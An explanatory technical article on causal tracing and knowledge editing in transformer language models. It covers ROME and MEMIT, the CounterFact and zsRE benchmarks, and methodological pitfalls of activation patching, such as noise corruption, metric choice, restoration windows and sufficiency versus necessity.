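# Causal tracing and knowledge editing: what a trace shows and what an edit needs

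## How a language model recalls a fact, and what it means to edit one

Causal tracing is a method for finding which of a language model's internal states carry a fact while the model recalls it. Knowledge editing changes some of the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, so that the model gives a different answer about that fact and otherwise behaves as before. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts, and then rewrote weights there with an editing method they called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Many editing methods still trace first and then edit.

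Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for example (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). To test whether a model recalls the fact, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt, "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and look at what the model predicts next. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editing method MEMIT, notes that this format leaves out mathematical and procedural knowledge and reasoning about space or time. Triples also have a direction, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" count as two facts, and changing both takes two edits.

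### A grid of tokens and layers

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes a prompt as a grid. One axis runs over the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other over the model's layers, of which GPT-2 XL has 48. Each cell holds a vector called a hidden state, so a ten-token prompt fills 480 cells. The hidden state of token i after layer l is the state one layer earlier plus two contributions:

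$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here a is the output of the layer's attention part, and m is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the feed-forward part. The model predicts the next token from the last token's state after the last layer.

Each layer adds its output to the state at a token position, so that state is a running total of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so attention at layer 30 can use what an MLP added at layer 5.

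Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. It copies information from the residual stream at one position to the stream at a later position, so a token can't use information from the tokens after it. An MLP takes the vector at a single position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds the outcome back at the same position.

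This has a consequence that is easy to miss. In the Space Needle prompt, no computation at "Needle" has access to the words "in the city of". Whatever an MLP adds there, at the last subject token, cannot depend on the prompt asking for a city rather than a height or an architect. (In a prompt like "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", part of the relation comes first, and then it can.)

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found that, roughly, GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J first recall many attributes of a subject and later select among them. The early MLPs add these attributes to the state at the last subject token. When they converted GPT-2 XL's layer-40 state for "Iron Man" into a ranking of words, the top entries included Marvel, Avenger, armor and Stark. Information about the relation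 then reaches the final token of the prompt, and attention in the upper layers picks out the requested attribute, a pattern they observed in about 70 percent of predictions. The lookup stage is the part in which MLPs add the subject's attributes, and the extraction stage is the part in which later components pick one and turn it into an answer.

### Weights and activations

Weights are the entries of the model's matrices, including the two in every MLP. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the vectors in the equation above, which the model recomputes for each prompt.

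A trace measures activations. An edit changes weights.

During a trace, the experimenter overwrites activations at particular positions in one prompt, and the model is unchanged after the run. An edit changes the model's weights, and the change persists. It can also affect more than the intended fact, because the same MLP matrix multiplies a vector at every token of every prompt. A change meant for the Space Needle therefore has some chance of affecting what the model outputs about the Eiffel Tower, or about subjects unrelated to towers.

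Meng and colleagues intervened on activations in the first half of their paper and on weights in the second, and they used the second half to test the first. If the traced components store facts, writing a new fact into their weights should work.

### Why anyone edits a model

The practical reason to edit a model is that facts change after training ends. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the usual argument that retraining from scratch often costs too much, and that fine-tuning (further training on the new material) frequently makes a model lose things it had learned. A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics card. After the United States elections of November 8, 2022, the MEMIT team edited GPT-J to add the winners of the congressional and governors' races. The edited model gave the new answer for every prompt used to make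 the edit and for 94 percent of the paraphrases.

A developer can update a model without changing its weights, either by keeping new facts in an external store or by retrieving relevant text and putting it in the prompt. Neither method requires knowing where in the network a fact is stored. Unlike these methods, editing the weights can also serve as an experiment on how models store facts. Meng and colleagues offered ROME for this purpose, as a tool for studying storage and not as a practical method for large-scale training. A researcher who wants to learn where a model stored the old governor's name needs the edit to work for the right reason, while a developer who only wants the model to name the new governor just needs it to work.

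Causal tracing and knowledge editing both need access to a model's weights, and most of this work uses fairly small open models. In a November 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues test on Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, and still include the older GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

### What counts as a successful edit

Suppose someone edits Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball, an example from the MEMIT paper. The field judges the result on four measures.

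| Measure | What should happen after the edit | Usual score on CounterFact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficacy | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" leads to baseball | Share of edits where the new object is more probable than the old one |
| Generalization | "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" also leads to baseball | The same comparison on paraphrases |
| Specificity | Kobe Bryant still plays basketball | Share of prompts about similar subjects where the old object remains more probable |
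| Fluency | Longer text about Jordan does not degenerate into "baseball baseball baseball" | Variety of two- and three-word sequences in generated text |

The names vary between papers. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) uses reliability, generality and locality for the first three, while *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses rewrite accuracy and rephrase accuracy for efficacy and generalization.

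High efficacy alone is easy to achieve. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on each new fact, efficacy was 100 percent and generalization 96.6, but specificity fell to 10.3 because the new answer had spread to nearly all the similar subjects. Capping how far each weight could move raised specificity to 78.6 percent but lowered generalization to 47.9, so about half the time the edit held only for the original wording. The summary score in these papers is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity, which is low if any one of the three is low.

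### CounterFact and zsRE

Most of these numbers come from two datasets. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, with 21,919 records, for edits that make a model assert something false. Each record takes a true triple and replaces its object with another that fits the relation. The dataset uses false facts because a model may already give a true "new" fact a fair probability, which makes the edit look better than it is. A counterfactual object usually starts out much less probable than the true one.

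In one record the subject is Gazi University, the relation is the location of its headquarters, and the edit moves it from Ankara to Glasgow. The record contains:

- the prompt for the edit itself, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in";
- two paraphrase prompts, one of them "Gazi University is headquartered in";
- ten neighborhood prompts about other subjects for which the old answer is true, such as "Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in", where the model should still answer Ankara;
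- generation prompts that call on the fact indirectly, for instance by asking which restaurants surround the headquarters.

The neighborhood prompts are the hard part. Meng and colleagues chose subjects that share the old object because they expected the model's internal vectors for those subjects to be close to the vector for the edited subject. An edit is most likely to change facts about other subjects by mistake when their vectors are close to the edited one.

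zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older question-answering dataset that editing researchers adapted. Its records ask for true facts, such as the year in which the Panzer 58 tank was commissioned. Each has a paraphrase, plus one unrelated question drawn at random, and the random draw makes for a weak test of damage. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2 percent on the unrelated questions, and after edits by seven different methods it scored between 23.2 and 24.9. On CounterFact's neighborhood prompts, editing methods applied to the same model ranged from 5.5 to 75.4 percent.

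Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already rates the false object as more probable than the true one in 22.2 percent of CounterFact records, and the true one as more probable on 78.1 percent of neighborhood prompts, so these are the baselines for judging an edit's scores. The original scoring compares only those two objects. The Gazi University edit passes once Glasgow is more probable than Ankara, even if the model's top answer is Istanbul. Liu and colleagues require the new object to be the most probable output, and for locality they check whether the model keeps its original output on unrelated prompts. After 1,000 edits to Qwen3-8B with their best-documented method, they report 98.8 percent success and 11.3 percent locality on CounterFact. That 11.3 percent isn't comparable to ROME's 75.4 percent, because the tests differ and ROME's score was measured after one edit rather than a thousand accumulated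 ones.

Specificity is the least reliable of the standard measures, even at measuring what it is meant to measure. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the usual specificity scores correlate only weakly with how strongly a method protects other knowledge.

### The locate-then-edit assumption

The idea of changing a fact at a particular place in the network owes a lot to an earlier account of what MLPs, or feed-forward layers, do. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) noted that these layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and proposed that they work as memories. On this view, each row of the first matrix is a key, which responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second matrix is a value, which the layer adds to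 its output in proportion to the response. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the 25 training passages that most strongly activated each, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Some keys responded to a particular final word, others to a topic such as television shows.

The evidence on values was weaker. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the word that followed the key's top passage for up to 3.5 percent of values. That is thousands of times the chance rate but still small, and in the lower layers the agreement was close to zero.

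These experiments concerned word patterns and topics, not triples. Geva's team had looked at one neuron at a time. Meng and colleagues extended the work to facts and treated the whole second matrix as one memory that maps a vector for the subject to a vector for its properties. This interpretation also applies to the gated MLPs of newer models. *MuEdit* (2026) explains that these MLPs compute the key in a more elaborate first step, but the output matrix still maps it to a value.

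Locate-then-edit methods rest on this view. They assume, as *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) spells out, that the information a model uses to predict o from s and r sits in the key-value structure of its feed-forward layers. They first identify the layers that store the fact, usually by causal tracing, and then change the weights there. Meng and colleagues' original hypothesis was more specific, placing the fact in the middle-layer MLPs as they process the last subject token. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. All of this involves an inference from activations to weights. Because restoring a state brings the answer back, certain matrices are taken to store the answer and to be the ones to change. In ROME, the trace guides the choice of layer and token position. A separate optimization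 produces the new value, and statistics on a sample of Wikipedia text are used to protect other facts.

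## Running a causal trace

To trace a fact, an experimenter runs the model on one prompt many times, damages the subject's name, and restores internal states one at a time to find out which of them bring the right answer back. Meng and colleagues used three kinds of run. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle", they go like this:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenter saves every hidden state and notes the probability of "Seattle".
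2. In the corrupted run, the model receives the same prompt. As soon as it has turned the tokens into embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and leaves the other words alone. The rest of the computation runs normally, and the probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
3. In the restored run, the model starts from the same noisy embeddings. At one token and one layer, the experimenter overwrites the hidden state with the one saved from the clean run. Later computations continue without interference, and the experimenter notes the probability again.

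The noise is Gaussian, with mean zero and a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. Each restored run tests one token at one layer, so a full trace of a ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes 480 restored runs. Meng and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with ten different draws of noise. The result is a heat map with tokens on one axis and layers on the other.

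Overwriting a hidden state restores more than one layer's work. The state is a running total, so the clean state of "Needle" at layer 15 contains everything that attention and MLPs had added there by that point, including what attention had copied from the undamaged word "Space". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress this when they explain how to read such experiments. (Activation patching is the general name for copying activations from one run into another, and some researchers use it and "causal tracing" interchangeably.)

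### Total and indirect effects

The formulas come from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2001, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that passes through aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug from a patient but giving them as much aspirin as they would have taken while on the drug. Any change in the patient's condition then comes from the aspirin.

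Nobody can observe the same patient with and without the drug, so estimating this effect in medicine takes extra assumptions. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, pointed out that language models avoid this problem because a researcher can run the same sentence under any intervention. They studied gender bias, using neurons and attention heads as the mediators. For instance, they changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", recorded a neuron's value, and inserted that value while the model processed the original sentence. In GPT-2 small, ten of the 144 attention heads together had as much effect as all 144.

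In a causal trace, the noised subject corresponds to the untreated patient, the clean subject to the drug, and the hidden state to the aspirin. Write P[o] for the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P∗[o] for its probability in the corrupted run, and add the restored state as a subscript for the third run. The total effect (TE) and the indirect effect (IE) of a state are then

$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

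$$\text{IE}(h_i^{(l)}) = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean}\ h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

Averaging over many facts gives the average total effect (ATE) and, for each layer and type of token position, the average indirect effect (AIE).

As an illustration, suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. The total effect is 0.922. If restoring one state raises the probability to 0.462, its indirect effect is 0.461. Dividing the second by the first gives the fractional effect:

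$$\frac{0.462 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} = 0.5$$

So restoring this one state recovers half of what the noise removed. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) defines the indirect effect as this fraction. Using the fraction makes models easier to compare, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a normalized effect because the gap between clean and corrupted runs varies widely across models.

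The fractions for different states do not add up to 1. The state at layer 15 contains most of what the state at layer 14 contained, so restoring either one can bring back the same half of the answer.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts for which GPT-2 XL, when continuing the prompt freely, produced the correct object before any other capitalized word. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean runs and 8.47 percent in the corrupted runs, and they reported an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

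Restoring a state had the largest effects in two regions of the grid. The late site is in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, where a large effect is expected because restoring the final state necessarily restores the whole answer. The early site is in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring the single state there at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points on average, nearly half the total effect, even though the subject's other tokens stayed noisy.

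To find out which part of the layer was responsible, they restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs instead of whole states. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, which suggested to them that the decisive information builds up over several layers, so they restored the outputs of ten adjacent layers at once, called a restoration window. At the last subject token, MLP outputs then had an average indirect effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the late site, where a window centered on layer 32 brought the probability back to 16.5 percent. The 6.6 and 1.6 points are not a breakdown of the 8.7 points, because they come from restoring windows of ten outputs and the 8.7 comes from restoring one complete state.

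Traces of individual facts often differ from the average. When the researchers picked the best layer at the last subject token separately for each fact, restoration brought the probability to 19.5 percent, a gain of about 11 points. The peak evidently falls at different layers for different facts. Sometimes the decisive token is an earlier subject token, such as "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" or "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". In one prompt about a musician, no run of MLP outputs inside the name was decisive, and the model seemed to predict "piano" from the word "performing".

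They found a similar pattern in smaller GPT-2 models, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, with peaks at different layers. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) used a faster approximation to patching and reports the same two sites in every language model it covers, but with attention as well as MLPs active at the early site. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 17 models with 100 facts each. Most GPT and Llama models matched the original result. In Qwen 2.5 models, and in DeepSeek models distilled from Qwen, the early attention layers at the last subject token also had large effects. The position of the early site has therefore held up better across models than the claim that it is in the MLPs.

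### Severing the MLPs

Restoring the state at the early site could help in two ways. The state might already contain the attribute, in this case the city, or it might contain only a clean representation of the subject, which later MLPs at the same token need to look up the city. An ordinary trace gives a high score in both cases.

To tell them apart, Meng and colleagues changed the third run. They first recorded the outputs of the MLPs at the chosen subject token in the corrupted run. Then they restored a clean state at that token as before, but forced the later MLPs there to output the recorded values. The clean state could still influence the answer through attention and the residual stream, but no longer through those MLPs. This follows a general method in Pearl's paper for measuring the effect along selected paths, which lets those paths vary and fixes the inputs from all other paths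 at their reference values.

With the MLPs severed, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept nearly all of theirs. This suggests that an early state helps because later MLPs process it, and that this processing is mostly finished by the upper middle layers. The result is stronger evidence than the 6.6 points from the ten-layer windows, since it links a whole state's effect to the MLP computation that follows. It also fits the lookup stage that Geva and colleagues later described.

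When Meng and colleagues severed attention in the same way, they found no comparable gap. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the earlier tokens of the name are still noisy in a restored run. Attention at the last subject token therefore has little clean information to collect from them, and freezing its output can't change much.

Choe and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen. For each model they severed the layer in which the indirect effects were most concentrated:

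| Model | Loss of effect, attention severed | Loss of effect, MLP severed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |

By this test, attention hardly matters in Qwen, although restoring it had a large effect. They then set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. Removing early attention this way substantially reduced the count in Qwen. They concluded that severing underestimates the importance of attention because information can bypass the blocked layer. The two tests measure different outcomes, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Severing provides good evidence that MLPs matter at the early site, but a small effect from severing attention is poor evidence that attention doesn't matter there.

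### Noise or a swapped subject

An experimenter can run the model on a prompt about a different subject instead of adding noise. The clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted one "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter copies states from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely. The two names must have the same number of tokens so that positions match.

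Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in windows of five layers. They found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

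Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never met in training. Their evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small must complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and on clean prompts they give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. When a name was swapped, these heads kept working normally and attended to the other person. When noise was added, they split their attention, with 0.26 going to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Restoring an earlier group of heads then repaired the model's preference fully in the swapped prompts but only about halfway in the noised ones. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping gave a sharper peak than noise did.

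Part of the difference may have a simpler cause. Noise destroys almost everything about the subject, while a swap preserves whatever the two subjects share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that recognize political leaders in general or that make the answer a country. Similarly, if some early MLPs do the same work for every landmark, a swap will miss components that noise would detect.

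The early site does not depend on noise. Sen Sharma and colleagues always swapped subjects instead of adding noise, and in Pythia-2.8b, an ordinary transformer, they still found that MLP outputs had effects at the early site but not at the late one.

Noise is the more convenient method because it works for any name and needs no matching prompt, but the results depend on how strong the noise is. When Meng and colleagues reduced it from three standard deviations to one, the total effect became too small to trace. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a model can still recover the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than the original level. The shape of the noise matters less. Uniform noise and Gaussian noise fitted to the actual distribution of embeddings both gave smaller but usable effects.

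Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping unless the tokens don't line up or no similar subject exists, and using noise in those cases. Researchers have only partly followed this advice. *PatchLens* (2026) presents patching between two real prompts as the standard experiment, but *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) and *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) still use noise at three standard deviations. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) takes the original three-run method as its starting point for a speech model.

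### Probability or logit difference

Meng and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer. The main alternative is the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's logit, for example "Paris" minus "Rome". Logits are the raw scores that a model assigns to tokens before converting them to probabilities. With swapped subjects, the wrong answer is the other subject's answer, but with noise the experimenter has to pick one.

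Each layer's addition to the residual stream shifts the logits by a roughly fixed amount, but the effect on a token's probability depends on where that probability started. Adding 2 to one token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.1 percent to 0.7 percent and one of 30 percent to 76 percent, so the same contribution can look negligible or decisive.

The choice of metric affects where the early site appears. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every position, summed the effects over all layers, and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

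| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the trace used noise and measured logit difference, the middle tokens of the name had more total effect than the last token. This weakens the claim that the last subject token is special. I would not read it as refuting the early site, because the ratio sums over all layers and doesn't measure how sharply the effects peak.

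Measuring probability also makes it hard to detect components that work against the right answer. If the corrupted run gives the answer a probability of 0.03, such a component can lower it by at most 0.03, which is easy to mistake for chance variation. On the John-and-Mary task, two heads are known to work against the right name. With swapped names, only one of them was detectable using probability, but both were detectable using logit difference.

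Logit difference can also mislead, because it rises when the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit stays the same. After corruption, the wrong answer is often the model's top answer, so any restoration that disrupts the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a recovery. Checking the two logits separately shows whether this has happened. Lu and colleagues did so for one component of a Qwen3 model and found that most of the 0.463 gain came from a 0.394 rise in the right token's logit, and the rest from a 0.069 fall in the wrong token's. Even so, the right token never became the model's top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most, but suggest computing several metrics, since this takes almost no extra computation once the runs are complete.

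### How many layers to restore together

Restoring a single MLP layer in GPT-2 XL has a small effect, and restoring a window of layers makes the effect easier to see. But a window's score measures the combined effect of all its layers. In a heat map made with ten-layer windows, the value plotted at layer 17 comes from restoring layers 13 to 22.

Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring several neighboring MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiment, restoring the layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three, five and ten layers. The single-layer peak, at layer 15, was fairly weak. They suggest that restoring several layers at once may keep corrupted information from spreading between them, or that the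 layers may jointly carry out a step that none can perform alone. They advise starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

Even a single layer can be too coarse a unit. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Lu and colleagues restored whole expert layers at the prompt's last token, then individual experts. In Qwen3-30B, one expert among 128 accounted for about half of the best layer's effect. In Mixtral-8x7B, the expert they selected did worse than the other active expert, and only the pair together explained the layer's effect.

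### How many facts to average

Published traces average over 100 to 1,000 facts. More facts give narrower confidence intervals, and with 1,000 the difference between peaks and their surroundings in GPT-2 XL was clearly significant. But averaging hides the cases in which another token or layer is decisive, so it helps to look at some individual traces as well.

The selection of facts matters as much as their number. Researchers trace only facts that the model recalls correctly, and often only those for which corrupting the input has enough effect. Lu and colleagues required one-token answers, a clear margin in favor of the right answer in the clean run, and a minimum drop after noise was added. About 66 percent of the facts they scanned passed for Qwen3 and 44 percent for Mixtral, so the averages describe recall only on facts that suit the method.

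They also chose the best layer on 128 facts and then tested it on 128 others, a precaution that most tracing papers skip. In Qwen3, layer 44 was best on both sets. In Mixtral, layer 19 was best on the first set but layer 21 was slightly ahead on the second, which is a reason to report a band of layers for that model. However, they used only one noise draw per fact, so chance may affect their results more than it would affect an average over ten draws.

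### How a bad choice shows in the output

Heimersheim and Nanda plotted several metrics for the same patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 and was otherwise flat. Around layer 17, the logit difference rose modestly, while the probability rose sharply. A reader who saw only one of these curves could easily pick the wrong layer.

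| Sign in the output | Probable cause | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every cell is close to zero | The noise is too weak, so there is little to restore | Check the total effect first |
| A few facts have fractional effects far above 1 or below 0 | Corruption barely changed the answer, so the denominator is near zero | Drop those facts, or cap extreme values at the 5th and 95th percentiles as *Trust, but Don't Verify* does |
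| One layer leaps while its neighbors stay flat | Probability or rank crossed a threshold | Plot the logit difference |
| No component has a clearly negative effect | The corrupted probability is already near zero | Use the logit difference |
| The peak grows faster than the window | Layers are acting jointly | Restore single layers and add up their effects |
| The logit difference rises but the right answer gains nothing | Restoration has lowered the wrong answer's logit | Plot both logits |
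| A component known to help appears harmful | Noise has disrupted it, as Zhang and Nanda suspect for one early head in GPT-2 small | Swap the subject |

### The same two sites in Mamba

Mamba is a language model without attention or MLPs. Each layer has a state-space component, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a gate that regulates that flow. Sen Sharma and colleagues traced 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b by substituting one subject for another, such as Pelé for Michael Jordan.

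Restoring whole states again had strong effects at both sites, the early and middle layers at the last subject token and the later layers at the last token of the prompt. The effect shifted sharply from the first site to the second at about layer 46. Up to that layer only the last subject token mattered, and after it restoring the prompt's last token brought back the full answer.

The outputs of Mamba's state-space component had strong effects only at the late site, much like attention in a transformer. No component had strong effects at the early site and weak ones at the late site, as MLPs do in Pythia-2.8b. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak. A severing test didn't single out a component either, because blocking the gate, the state-space component or the layer's combined output at the last subject token each reduced the effect of states below about layer 27. Blocking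 the combined output reduced it most, as expected, since that also blocks the other two. The trace in Mamba therefore identifies a token position and a range of layers, but not which of a layer's matrices to edit.

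## What a trace does and does not establish

A large indirect effect shows only that, on one prompt and with one kind of corruption, restoring a clean hidden state was enough to recover much of the original answer's probability. It does not show whether the model depends on that state, which someone planning to edit a weight matrix would want to know first.

### Enough to restore, or needed

In a hypothetical model, only two layers, A and B, matter for a fact, and neither depends on the other's output. The restoration score is the share of the lost answer that comes back when the experimenter puts one layer's clean output into the corrupted run. The removal score is the share of the answer that disappears when the experimenter puts one layer's corrupted output into the clean run.

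If either of two layers, A and B, can produce the answer alone, then restoring either one in the corrupted run, where both are damaged, brings the whole answer back. Removing A from the clean run does not change the answer, because B still produces it. If the answer requires both layers, restoring A in the corrupted run has no effect while B is still damaged, but removing A from the clean run eliminates the answer.

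| How the layers combine | Restore A or B alone | Remove A or B alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 0 |
| The answer takes both | 0 | 1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda use the same two cases, as OR and AND gates, to explain why the two experiments can give different results. Restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient for the answer, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. Standard causal tracing only restores states. It would find both layers in the OR model, though that model needs only one of them, and would find neither in the AND model.

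GPT-2 XL may contain some of both. Its MLP outputs had a clear effect only in groups, as we would expect if the layers depend on each other or if each adds a little.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, treat this as a general problem with patching results. An experiment shows that intervening on a set of components shifts the output on average, and the researchers then call that set "the mechanism". That phrase implies that the model needs these components and that no others would do, and the experiment establishes neither. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They recommend running both the restoration test and the removal test.

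The two tests can disagree for another reason, which Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out for a simplified network. Each component i writes a fixed direction into the residual stream with a strength α that depends on the prompt x, and β is how much that direction counts toward the answer. Copying the component's output from prompt A into prompt B, or deleting the component while the model processes B, changes the answer's score by

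$$\text{copy: } \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)] \qquad\qquad \text{delete: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$$

Copying a component from one prompt into another measures how much its contribution differs between them, while deleting it measures its whole contribution on one prompt. The size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. For example, suppose two components each contribute +3 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, and the model answers "Seattle" when the total is positive. The totals are 6 and −2. Copying either component from A into B gives 3 − 1 = 2, which flips the answer to "Seattle". Deleting either one leaves 3 on A and −1 on B. Neither answer changes, so deletion alone would make each component look dispensable.

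Conversely, a component that contributes equally on both prompts has a copying effect of exactly zero, however much the answer depends on it. This matters for editing because a trace measures only the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, while a change to the weights affects everything the component does. Khemais's formulas assume that deleting one component leaves the outputs of all the others unchanged, which is often false in real models.

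### Carried or stored

A trace can also point to a layer that only passes the fact along. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer makes "Prize" more likely when it detects both words there. If both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize". Restoring only the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still corrupted. Yet removing the head from a clean run breaks the completion. The neuron's saved output came from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so restoring that output also restores the head's effect.

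The same thing could happen with the Space Needle. Suppose the MLP at layer 5 links the name to Seattle and writes this into the residual stream, and the MLP at layer 17 amplifies whatever city is represented there. Restoring the clean output of layer 17 would raise the probability of "Seattle", so the heat map would show an effect at that layer even though the weights that link the landmark to the city are at layer 5. Restoring MLP outputs instead of whole hidden states does not remove the problem, because the saved output was still computed from a clean input.

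Ordinary patching can't distinguish a layer that passes a signal on from one that boosts or dampens a signal that also reaches the output directly. To separate these cases, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, where the restored activation affects only one chosen later component and everything else receives the corrupted version. Meng and colleagues ran a similar but coarser severing test, which gave evidence that the MLPs at the subject's token contribute to the model's answer. But they froze all the later MLPs at that token together, so the result can't identify the matrix that links the name to the city.

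Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing shows where a forward pass carries factual information, and that choosing which weights to change is a separate question. They also hypothesize that many layers could store a given fact and some of them happen to. If so, a peak in the trace would be little help in identifying which other layers could have stored it.

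### Later layers that make up for a loss

One can test whether an answer depends on a traced component by removing the component from a clean run and checking whether the answer changes. Later layers often compensate for the removal, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the component was unused in the original run.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how far the logit of the model's top answer fell. They compared this fall with the layer's direct effect, which is the amount its original output added to that logit, not counting any contribution through later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. It would be expected to fall by at least that much,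 because the later layers also lose the original output as input.

They traced the difference to two changes. After one attention layer was removed, a later one contributed more, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70 percent of the loss, so a layer that had added 1.0 to the answer's logit would appear to add only about 0.3. This happened even though the model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

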